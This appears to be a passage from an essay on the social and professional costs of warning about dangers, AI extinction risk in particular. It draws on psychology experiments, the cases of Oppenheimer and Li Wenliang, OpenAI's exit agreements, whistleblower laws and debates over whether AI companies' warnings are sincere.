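A speaker who seems less warm can still influence people, however. In *Speak up for Change*, the doctoral thesis behind these experiments, Steentjes (2014) found that watching a confrontation made people more inclined to take environmental action if the confronter gave a scientific reason for objecting. Silence can also reduce support for a cause. Steentjes and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw an environmental activist let an anti-recycling remark pass later reported less support for recycling themselves.

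### Activist stereotypes

Listeners also judge a speaker by the kind of person they think she is. Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto found in 2013 that North Americans tended to see feminists and environmentalists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic. The researchers then tested whether these stereotypes made people less willing to listen.

According to University of Toronto's *Haters*, 89 students read a profile of a journalist and an article about women's rights that she had supposedly written. Some were told that she was a typical feminist, some that she was an atypical one, and some nothing about her feminism. They all answered 22 questions about their plans, such as whether they would join a women's rights initiative. Those who thought a typical feminist had written the article were less motivated to take such actions, although everyone had read the same article.

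*Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) adds that in one of the studies the typical feminist took part in rallies, while the atypical one organised social events to raise money. A study of 140 Americans found a similar effect with a militant environmentalist. He inspired readers less, partly because they saw him as a stereotypical activist and partly because they did not want to associate with him. Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists* summarises all five studies as showing that negative stereotypes made people less willing to associate with advocates and to do what they recommended.

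Only about 30 students read each version of the journalist's profile in these experiments, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Activist stereotypes also vary, and movements may be able to use the positive ones, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

People who worry about AI have their own stereotype, the doomer. The label is usually dismissive and refers to someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. If Bashir's results also apply to AI, a person could find the argument for AI risk convincing and still avoid the people who make it, because she doesn't want her friends to think of her as a doomer.

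### When most people agree but nobody knows it

A cool reception can easily mislead onlookers into thinking that the group disagrees with the speaker. Most members may privately agree with her but think that most others do not, a situation psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It can sustain itself, because those who agree keep quiet and each person's silence misleads the rest. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence.

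Suppose seven people on a team of ten are worried about a project, but each will speak only after two others have. Nobody speaks, and the team looks unanimous. If two of the seven speak anyway, the other five follow, and the worried majority becomes visible even though nobody's opinion has changed. The first two also face most of the social consequences, because they speak while they still seem to be alone.

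Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, studied students at Pennsylvania State University. Many more students were concerned about climate change than doubted it, but only 30% of the 89 students in a pilot study realised that most of the others were concerned. Geiger and Swim then asked 305 students who did not doubt climate change how likely they would be to bring it up if the conversation turned to the weather while they were working on a project in the library.

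Students rated how likely they were to raise the subject on a scale from -2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who knew that most others were concerned averaged -0.23, while those who wrongly believed that most others were doubtful averaged -0.85. The mistaken group expected to seem less competent if they raised the subject, which partly explained their greater reluctance. How warm or likeable they expected to seem did not explain it. Students' beliefs about the American public's views made no difference, presumably because the public would not be present for the conversation.

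Geiger and Swim followed this with an experiment in a real classroom. They told 194 students that they were about to discuss climate change in small groups, and showed them a made-up graph of their classmates' opinions. Some students saw a graph showing that most of their classmates were concerned, and others saw one showing that most were unconcerned. Students were more willing to talk when the graph agreed with them, and this was as true of sceptics as of concerned students. Again, the fear of looking incompetent explained the reluctance, and the fear of seeming cold did not.

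People who kept quiet about climate change feared looking ignorant, whereas Alex lost warmth and closeness for speaking up. The situations differ, since mentioning the climate in a library is much milder than calling a classmate's remark stupid. But if people stay quiet mainly because they fear looking foolish, learning enough to answer obvious questions may do more to get them talking than reassurance that their friends will still like them. The same is probably true of AI, where non-experts can expect technical objections.

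People also underestimate how many others in their country support fighting global warming. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 8,000 US adults in two waves. In the first wave, 79% said Americans should try to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that only 61% would say so. The same economists later surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found a wider gap: 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, while the average guess was 43%.

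Andre and colleagues then corrected the mistake for some of the 6,000 Americans in the second wave. Each respondent divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decisions of 25 people chosen at random. Learning that 79% of Americans thought people should try to fight global warming raised the average donation by $16, or about 6%. Learning that 62% said they were trying to do so themselves raised it by $12. Both facts also increased support for climate policies. They had the largest effects on climate change sceptics, who may have been surprised to find themselves in a minority.

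A later test in more countries was much less encouraging. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025, led by a different Geiger) studied 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change. In Brazil, for example, 88% believed this, but the average guess was 67%. Telling believers the true figure did not change their willingness to alter their lifestyles or their support for government action. It may have made them slightly more willing to express their opinion to strangers, by 0.05 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a person who had seen the true figure would be more willing than a person who hadn't in only about 51% of random pairings.

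The two results conflict less than they appear to. Geiger and colleagues analysed the correction only among people who already believed in human-caused climate change, while Andre and colleagues found their largest effects among sceptics. Learning that others believe humans affect the climate is also different from learning that they think people should act. And someone can learn little from a national percentage about the people she is about to talk to, whose views were what mattered to the students in Pennsylvania. A worried engineer would probably learn more from an anonymous survey of her own team than from a poll showing that most Americans are concerned about AI, though the survey might show that her colleagues do disagree with her.

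### Idiosyncrasy credit and weirdness points

Groups tolerate dissent more from some members than from others. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander suggested that members build up what he called idiosyncrasy credit by being useful to the group and meeting its expectations, and use it up when they deviate. A member with plenty of credit can say something strange and the others will consider it, or at least forgive it, but a member who has run out loses influence and may eventually have to leave.

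A person has credit only with a particular group, so a respected physicist may have none at a town meeting. Expectations also change with standing. A group may expect its leader to propose new ideas, in which case she loses little by doing so. In a later experiment, Hollander placed a competent accomplice in groups solving a problem together. The accomplice had more influence if he followed the group's procedures at first and broke them later than if he broke them from the start.

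Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, know a simpler version of this idea. In 2014 the writer Peter Hurford advised them that each person has a limited number of "weirdness points" and should spend them wisely. Someone who wants to persuade people to give more to charity should perhaps dress conventionally and not bring up three other unusual causes in the same conversation. Applied to AI, the advice might mean saving one's points for the claim about extinction, or avoiding that claim and talking about more familiar risks, such as fraud or terrorism.

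In Hollander's theory, members of a group can keep earning credit, which Hurford's fixed budget of points leaves out. An engineer who has fixed other people's bugs for two years can object to the project more freely than she could in her first week. She could even earn credit for a warning if it identified a fault that the team then repaired. Warnings of an unprecedented catastrophe seldom offer that chance, so people who give them have to earn credit through other work.

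Some dissenters have influence without first earning credit with the group. In experiments by Serge Moscovici and colleagues in the 1960s, two accomplices in groups of six called blue slides green. When they did so every time, some of the others began to call the slides green too, but inconsistent accomplices had almost no influence. The accomplices had no special standing, but their consistency may have made others wonder whether they were right. Judging the colour of slides is very different from judging catastrophic risk, but the result suggests that a speaker who keeps softening her claim to protect her standing may make it less persuasive.

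### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks many people are far too cautious when they talk about the danger. In MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that if a speaker mentions extinction apologetically, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. He sees no need to apologise, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said that the danger is serious. He adds that people sound evasive when they talk about milder risks than the one that worries them.

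Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a bigger worry, and that it could start within three years. If the story is representative, the guests were in the same position as the students in Pennsylvania, keeping quiet about a view that the official shared.

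His other main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He recalls asking seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares also acknowledges that few of the famous people who received unsolicited emails replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately.

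This is evidence that some serious people will support a blunt warning. It is weaker evidence that bluntness works better than hedging, because nobody sent a more cautious book to a similar group. Soares also leads an organisation whose purpose is to give this warning, so his colleagues will not become less friendly towards him for giving it. A junior official who said the same thing in a government department would take a much greater social risk.

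The dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how hard it is to learn from single cases. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill told him that it had been slightly too controversial and might have survived in a weaker form. Soares believed it had been too timid. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who discussed regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for established firms. Soares concluded that politicians had not understood that the danger was extinction, and he thought a bill that mainly asked for annual reports gave them little reason to think it was. He admits that he and his friend each interpreted the same events to fit what they already believed.

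Readers made further objections when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. One argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and that politicians had become more receptive because AI had improved, not because anyone had spoken more bravely. Another objection was that Soares's anecdotes show which beliefs people will accept but are little evidence of how best to express them. Soares replied that he remembered expecting an explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he added that this could be hindsight.

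The experimental evidence partly supports both Soares and the advocates of weirdness points. Soares says he uses "cowardice" to refer to a message's content, not its tone, and he accepts that seeming arrogant can cause a backlash. Alex's mistake in the pub was insulting Sam, and none of the experiments found that calmly stating an alarming belief makes people seem less warm. Geiger and Swim's results also support Soares's suspicion that speakers overestimate how much their listeners disagree.

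The advice about weirdness points holds up better for matters other than the central claim. Bashir's readers responded better to an activist who did not fit the stereotype, and Hollander's groups listened to people who had shown that they could cooperate. Soares's own campaign depended on such credit, since his endorsers had earned their standing in other fields. A speaker can follow both pieces of advice by being conventional in manner and plain about the danger. They conflict only when stating the central claim would itself use up her standing. The choice then depends on what she wants, because losing colleagues is less of a setback for someone trying to change a public debate than for someone who hopes to advise the same committee for ten years.

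### Disruptive protest

Protesters make the same choice in public, usually in front of strangers. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in 2020 on what they call extreme protest, which people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants learned about protests by animal rights campaigners, opponents of Donald Trump, opponents of abortion and other movements. Some protesters blocked highways or vandalised property, while others used milder methods.

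In all six experiments, participants gave less support to a movement that used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause. Their politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference to these effects. They saw the extreme protests as immoral, felt less emotional connection with the protesters, and so identified less with the movement. This resembles Bashir's finding that people avoid a cause when they do not want to associate with its advocates.

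Activists may misjudge this reaction. A related paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, reported that self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these tactics win popular support. Extreme tactics win publicity and can pressure institutions. An issue that few people think about may need publicity more than approval, at least at first. These experiments could not measure the benefit of publicity because every participant had to read about the protest.

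A disruptive group may also help others in its movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported experiments on animal rights and climate change in which the presence of a radical group raised support for a moderate one. The radicals' tactics, rather than their demands, produced this effect by making the moderates look more reasonable. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After Just Stop Oil blocked a British motorway in 2022, people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is more moderate.

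Both sets of findings can be true because they concern support for different groups. Disruption can reduce support for the disrupters and increase support for a moderate group. The effect on the cause as a whole depends on whether a moderate group exists and whether the public can tell it apart from the radicals.

That last condition may be difficult for AI protest groups to meet. PauseAI campaigns for a halt through lawful rallies and lobbying, while members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Many people who seldom think about AI risk will not know the difference between two groups with such similar names, and may blame one for the other's actions. In September 2025 other protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A hunger strike mainly harms the striker, so it may avoid the hostility that blockades attract. The striker's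 willingness to suffer that harm is also evidence of sincerity, though some onlookers will still find the strike eccentric.

Evidence on how these groups affect opinion is largely anecdotal. In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's essay, a PauseAI volunteer who claimed to be very bad at organising said they had started a local chapter and had some positive effect on a federal representative's office. The experiments on other movements suggest that such quiet work carries little social risk. An AI researcher who joined a blockade might help a more moderate group but lose standing herself, and she would also risk prosecution or dismissal.

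## Punishment by employers and governments

An employer or a government can take away a warner's job, savings, access to secret information or freedom. This punishment discourages others from speaking and changes how much listeners believe the warner. Officials who punish a warner usually want the public to disbelieve her, but the punishment can later make her more credible, because people may take it as proof that she was sincere.

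### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of its members warned that the weapon might become an instrument of genocide. President Truman ordered the programme anyway. In 1954, after a hearing that lasted several weeks, the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

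The commissioners wrote of "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character, citing his friendships with communists and the lies he admitted telling security officers during the war. They denied that his opinion of the hydrogen bomb had counted against him. Los Alamos National Laboratory now says that the ruling had nothing to do with mishandling secrets and rested partly on his opposition to the bomb. Whatever the commissioners' reasons, their finding damaged his reputation for integrity without anyone having to answer his argument against the bomb.

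Losing his security clearance also made Oppenheimer a less competent adviser, because he could no longer read secret reports on nuclear weapons. Anyone who disagreed with him could reply that he did not know the current facts. Scientists mostly stood by him. Many of his former colleagues protested, and some physicists shunned Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, who had testified against him. Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Atomic Energy Commission gave him its Enrico Fermi Award in 1963, but it had not restored his clearance when he died in 1967.

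In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the U.S. government annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against him. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2022) that the commission had used a flawed process that violated its own regulations. According to her order, the commission's political leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in public debates about nuclear weapons.

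The annulment cleared Oppenheimer's name but did not settle whether he had been right about the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear weapons in the 1950s, and historians still argue about whether American restraint would have prevented that. A blogger who had campaigned for the annulment pointed out in *Oppenheimer Clearance Removal Vacated* (Lawyers, Guns & Money) that Granholm's statement did not mention the dispute over the hydrogen bomb.

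### Li Wenliang's reprimand

The Chinese authorities reversed themselves much faster in the case of Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. According to Human Rights in China, he told a private chat group of medical school classmates on 30 December 2019 that seven people connected with a local seafood market had SARS, which had killed hundreds of people in 2002 and 2003. He then added that tests had confirmed a coronavirus and laboratories were still identifying the type.

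Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading false information about the outbreak. They summoned Li on 3 January and made him sign a reprimand that threatened him with arrest. His first message was technically wrong because it called the disease SARS, when the virus was a new relative of the one that causes SARS. But a doctor who believed the message would have put on a mask, which was the right precaution.

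The reprimand discredited Li for only a few weeks. By the end of January the epidemic had shown that he was essentially right, and a commentary published by China's Supreme People's Court suggested that the public might have been better off believing the "rumour". Li caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 34. Elmer reported in the South China Morning Post that Li's death caused national outrage once people learned that the police had disciplined him.

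The central government sent investigators to Wuhan that same day. They reported on 19 March that the reprimand had been improper, and within hours the police withdrew it and apologised to Li's family. The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases* called this a startling admission of error by the Communist Party. Those responsible were punished lightly. Taiwan News reported that a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition.

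Beijing also limited what the admission implied. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) noted that the government had been steering criticism of the outbreak towards provincial officials. The state newspaper Global Times complained in *Wuhan police urged to revoke virus 'whistleblower' Li Wenliang's reprimand order* (2020) that people had used the case to attack China's political system. The state could therefore honour Li as a good doctor without conceding that citizens should be free to contradict the police.

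The US government took 68 years to withdraw its judgement against Oppenheimer. Li's family waited 11 weeks for the Chinese authorities to withdraw theirs, largely because it soon becomes clear in an epidemic whether a warning was right. People who warn of an unprecedented danger cannot count on being proved right so quickly. If an AI company dismissed an engineer for predicting a catastrophe in ten years' time, its judgement that she was unreliable might stand for most of those years.

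### Punished warners who were wrong

Li is famous because the epidemic happened, so stories like his can give the impression that authorities mostly punish people who turn out to be right. Suppose a country's police reprimand 1,000 people a year for spreading alarming rumours about disease, ten of the rumours prove true, and newspapers write about those ten. A reader who knows only the famous cases will think that a reprimand is a sign of truth, although 99% of the people reprimanded were wrong.

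In 1998, Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, helped start a scare that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Large studies found no link, and in 2010 Britain's General Medical Council struck him off the medical register for serious professional misconduct. Many of his followers took the decision as proof that the medical establishment feared him.

By Bayes' rule, punishment should make a listener more inclined to believe a warning only if authorities are more likely to punish a true warning than a false one. Sometimes they are, since an accurate warning may embarrass them more. But they also have good reasons to stop people spreading dangerous falsehoods, and an onlooker often can't tell which reason led to a punishment. The record also leaves out warners who were right but gave up before anyone found out.

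### Abuse of scientists during the pandemic

One way to reduce this problem is to ask a whole group of people who spoke out, whether or not they were right. The journal Nature did something close to this in 2021. Science media centres, which put journalists in touch with experts, sent its questionnaire to scientists on their COVID-19 lists in five countries, including the United Kingdom and Germany, and Nature itself wrote to researchers in the United States and Brazil whom the media had quoted prominently. Bianca Nogrady's article on the results, republished by Asia Research News, gives the main figures for the 321 who replied:

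- more than two-thirds had had negative experiences after speaking in the media or on social media
- 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence
- 15% had received death threats
- six people said that someone had physically attacked them

Van Noorden (2021), in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic*, acknowledges that the respondents chose to take part and were not a random sample. Scientists with a bad experience had more reason to answer, which would make the percentages too high. But scientists whom abuse had already driven out of public life were less likely to be on a media list, which would have the opposite effect. An earlier Australian survey with 50 respondents found death threats slightly less often, at 12%. Even if none of the scientists who ignored Nature's questionnaire had received death threats, about 48 people had received them for talking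 about COVID-19.

The abuse silenced some scientists. Those whom trolls attacked most often were the most likely to say that the attacks had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media. Britain's Science Media Centre asked more than 20 scientists to join a briefing on where the virus came from, and all declined. The abuse also continued after the emergency. Nogrady (2024) describes a man who came to the Texas home of the vaccine researcher Peter Hotez in June 2023 and filmed himself shouting questions.

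A majority of respondents reported attacks on their credibility, according to Times Higher Education, and 30% felt that their reputation had suffered. Natalia Pasternak, a Brazilian microbiologist, said that her attackers mocked her voice and appearance or claimed she was not a real scientist, but rarely disputed what she said. These are the scientists' own impressions, and Nature did not ask the public whether it trusted them less.

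Abuse was also a poor guide to who was right. Virologists who doubted that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory received death threats, and so did people who discussed vaccines without promoting either theory of the virus's origin. Alina Chan, a researcher who took the laboratory theory seriously, was also abused, and thought such attacks mainly made the attackers' own side look unreasonable. The pharmacologist Andrew Hill had published an analysis suggesting that the drug ivermectin helped COVID-19 patients. Admitting a mistake normally helps a scientist appear honest, but when Hill and his colleagues retracted the analysis because of doubts about one of the included studies, people sent him pictures of coffins and hanged bodies.

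Of the scientists who had suffered attacks, 44% never told their employer, but almost 80% of those who did found the employer very or somewhat supportive. Kuppalli, an American physician, had received a death threat by phone, and her employer gave her a parking space nearer her office and helped her block emails. Employers have less reason to help when the warning is about their own product.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

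Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who wanted to be free to warn the public, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's vested equity.

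Kokotajlo's refusal is much better evidence of sincerity than anything that happened to Oppenheimer or Li. Oppenheimer gave his advice in secret, to officials who had asked for it, and Li wrote to a private group of friends. Neither had much reason to expect punishment, so what they suffered later is weak evidence of how sure they were when they spoke. Kokotajlo knew in advance that he could lose his equity, and someone who did not take the danger seriously would probably have signed. He kept the equity, but this does not weaken the evidence, because he could not have relied on keeping it when he refused.

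The sacrifice has continued to give him credibility, though it isn't evidence that he judged the danger correctly. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection for AI staff, opened their article with his choice more than two years after he made it.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Six of the 13 withheld their names, which protected them but kept readers from checking what they knew or seeing them take a personal risk.

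A firing is harder to interpret when the employer gives a reason other than the warning. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. As in Oppenheimer's case, the stated reason concerns her character, so some listeners will trust her less even if the accusation is false. Other employees may decide that objecting is too risky.

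Punishment can silence people far more than it adds to their credibility. In the earlier invented example, Anna was more convincing when she would probably lose her job for warning, because she was then six times as likely to warn if the danger was real as if it was not. If the punishment were so severe that she warned only 6% of the time when the danger was real and 1% of the time when it was not, the ratio would still be 6 and her warning would be just as convincing. But she would stay silent in 94% of the cases where the danger was real. Her silence would also give almost no reassurance, since it would lower the listener's estimate of the probability of danger only from 5% to about 4.8%.

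### Legal protection for AI staff

A California law, SB 53, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect more people and also cover less severe dangers.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not yet law in mid-September 2026 |
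| Who is protected | Employees whose work is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage | Breaches of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
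| Whom they can tell | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

Early drafts of SB 53 covered many more workers, but late amendments removed many job roles, San Francisco Public Press reported. SB 53's omission of contractors matters because AI companies often hire them for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). California's general whistleblower law also leaves out contractors and covers only reports of lawbreaking, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Lawyers disagree about what a worker could win under SB 53. Mondaq tells employers that staff may sue for damages, while Tech Policy Press criticises the law for lacking compensatory damages.

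The federal bill has moved slowly. A tracker of AI legislation by the law firm Steptoe (2026), dated 3 August, listed only one enacted federal law, on another subject. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor. In mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the government. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its wording, such a law could weaken California's protections.

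The federal bill, if passed, would not fully prevent the punishments that OpenAI's former staff described. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it would not stop the company from demanding one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that sweeping agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company just for imposing such an agreement, and one penalty in 2024 was $18 million. The bill is also unclear on whether taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation.

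The bill is stronger on dismissals. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the decision to fire her, and could get her job back with double back pay. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose going further by having courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. They also object to the bill's wording on an employer's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, because a company could make a token response and then argue that the employee had no protection.

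Kokotajlo wanted employees to have a general right to warn the public, which neither law gives them. Gitau and colleagues would allow public warnings when reporting to the company or the authorities has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Companies can fairly argue for keeping this exception narrow, since publicly warning about a flaw in an AI system can also help attackers find it.

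Legal protection would make warnings less risky to give, so each one would be weaker evidence of sincerity. That is a real loss when the audience is the public, which can do little except judge the speaker. It matters much less when an employee reports to a regulator or a congressional committee, which can check her claims by demanding documents and questioning her managers instead of relying on what she gave up to speak.

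## Suspicion of the warner's motives

An AI executive who warns that AI could kill everyone seldom risks his job by saying so, and the warning may even help his company sell its product. Listeners can therefore reasonably suspect that he would say the same thing whatever the facts. People raised similar suspicions about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives, even though he gave up money to leave.

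### Two kinds of suspected bias

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken set out the standard account of this discounting in 1978. People usually expect a speaker to take a certain position because of what they know about his background and audience. If he says what they expected, they attribute it to those pressures and learn little about the subject. If he says something different, the most likely explanation is that the facts persuaded him. In their experiment, students read a speech that criticised a company for polluting a river, and it persuaded them more when the speaker's background or audience had led them to expect a defence of business.

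A listener can suspect a speaker of knowledge bias or reporting bias. Knowledge bias occurs when a speaker's background has given him a one-sided picture, so he is sincere but may be wrong. Reporting bias occurs when he knows better but tells the audience something convenient. For example, a geologist who has spent his career among people who doubt climate change may have knowledge bias, while one who accepts climate change in private but denies it to shareholders has reporting bias.

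Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that a speaker can be much more persuasive when he argues against his own interest. In their study, a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

Both experiments used short texts about invented people, and nobody pointed out a hidden motive, as a speaker's opponents usually do in real disputes. If someone had told the students that the criminal was hoping for early release, he would have seemed much less to be arguing against his own interest when he called for stronger courts.

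Reporting bias and knowledge bias both weaken a warning, but they have different remedies. Speakers suspected of reporting bias, or not saying what they really believe, can respond by making a sacrifice, such as giving up a job. This doesn't address knowledge bias, because a sincere person with a one-sided understanding would make the same sacrifice. Only evidence from people with different backgrounds can help with knowledge bias.

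### Why a company's warning is ambiguous

When an AI company warns that AI could overpower humanity, some listeners take the warning as a boast rather than an admission, because the power that makes an AI system dangerous also makes it valuable. A cigarette company that announced its product caused cancer would be unlikely to raise this suspicion, because that danger doesn't make cigarettes more valuable.

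After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, and he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (*'Gambling with our lives'*, Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026). The same report noted that sceptics see AI companies' warnings as a way of making their products seem all-powerful.

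In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Researchers who tried AI executives as messengers in focus groups stopped using them. Yet 30% of people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Several executives had called for a slowdown that month. Most of the public agreed with them about the pace of development without trusting them, so people must have had other reasons for wanting AI to slow down.

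### The charges against the companies

Critics often run several accusations together under the word "hype". They need separating, because evidence against one may leave another untouched.

The most familiar accusation is that the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, notes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation has to present its technology as the most powerful in history. A system powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

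Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction attracted customers, one would expect companies to use it in their advertisements. He could answer that such talk is aimed at investors, who care more about a technology's ultimate power. But investors also have to consider the chance of a ban, and within a day of Coxon's posts Sanders had promised one.

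Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that some executives gave these warnings before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risk from superintelligence in a recorded debate in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the worry for commercial reasons, but weaker evidence about why his company publicises it now, since a person can sincerely hold a belief and still find it useful.

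Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction lets executives avoid the harms AI already causes. She leaves aside whether they believe what they say, but finds the timing suspicious, because the calls for a slowdown came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The charge has some force as a point about attention. A senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence has less time to ask about a data centre's water supply. Ordinary people can also go to a council meeting about a planned data centre, but there is often nothing they can do about an extinction warning.

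Lennard's examples also suggest that the distraction, if anyone intended one, was not working. New York announced its classroom ban that same September. She also acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the latest round of warnings. That is evidence against the advertising charge, though share prices can move over a few days for many other reasons.

The charge of regulatory capture is that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Alexander thinks this is the most popular cynical explanation. Fixed costs such as audits and legal reviews do burden small companies more than large ones. But a rule can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Readers can therefore test the charge against the text of each proposal without guessing at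 anyone's motives.

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than the existing bill it resembled and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction seriously, so his criticism can't be explained by indifference to it. By his account, though, the draft might have let Anthropic escape stricter state rules, which is a different kind of self-interest from shutting out rivals.

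Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, makes a charge that would hold even if the warners were sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists respond to each alarm by investing more. Anthropic's history gives his argument some support. The company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now a public company worth $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

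Over the same decade, however, AI systems became far more capable and began to earn large revenues, which would have attracted investors without any warnings. Nobody can say how much less they would have invested if the worried researchers had kept quiet. If Marcus is right, people have a reason to warn differently or to stop helping to found AI companies, but not to think the danger is smaller, because a true warning can have bad effects.

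### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was better placed than an executive to escape these suspicions. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic.

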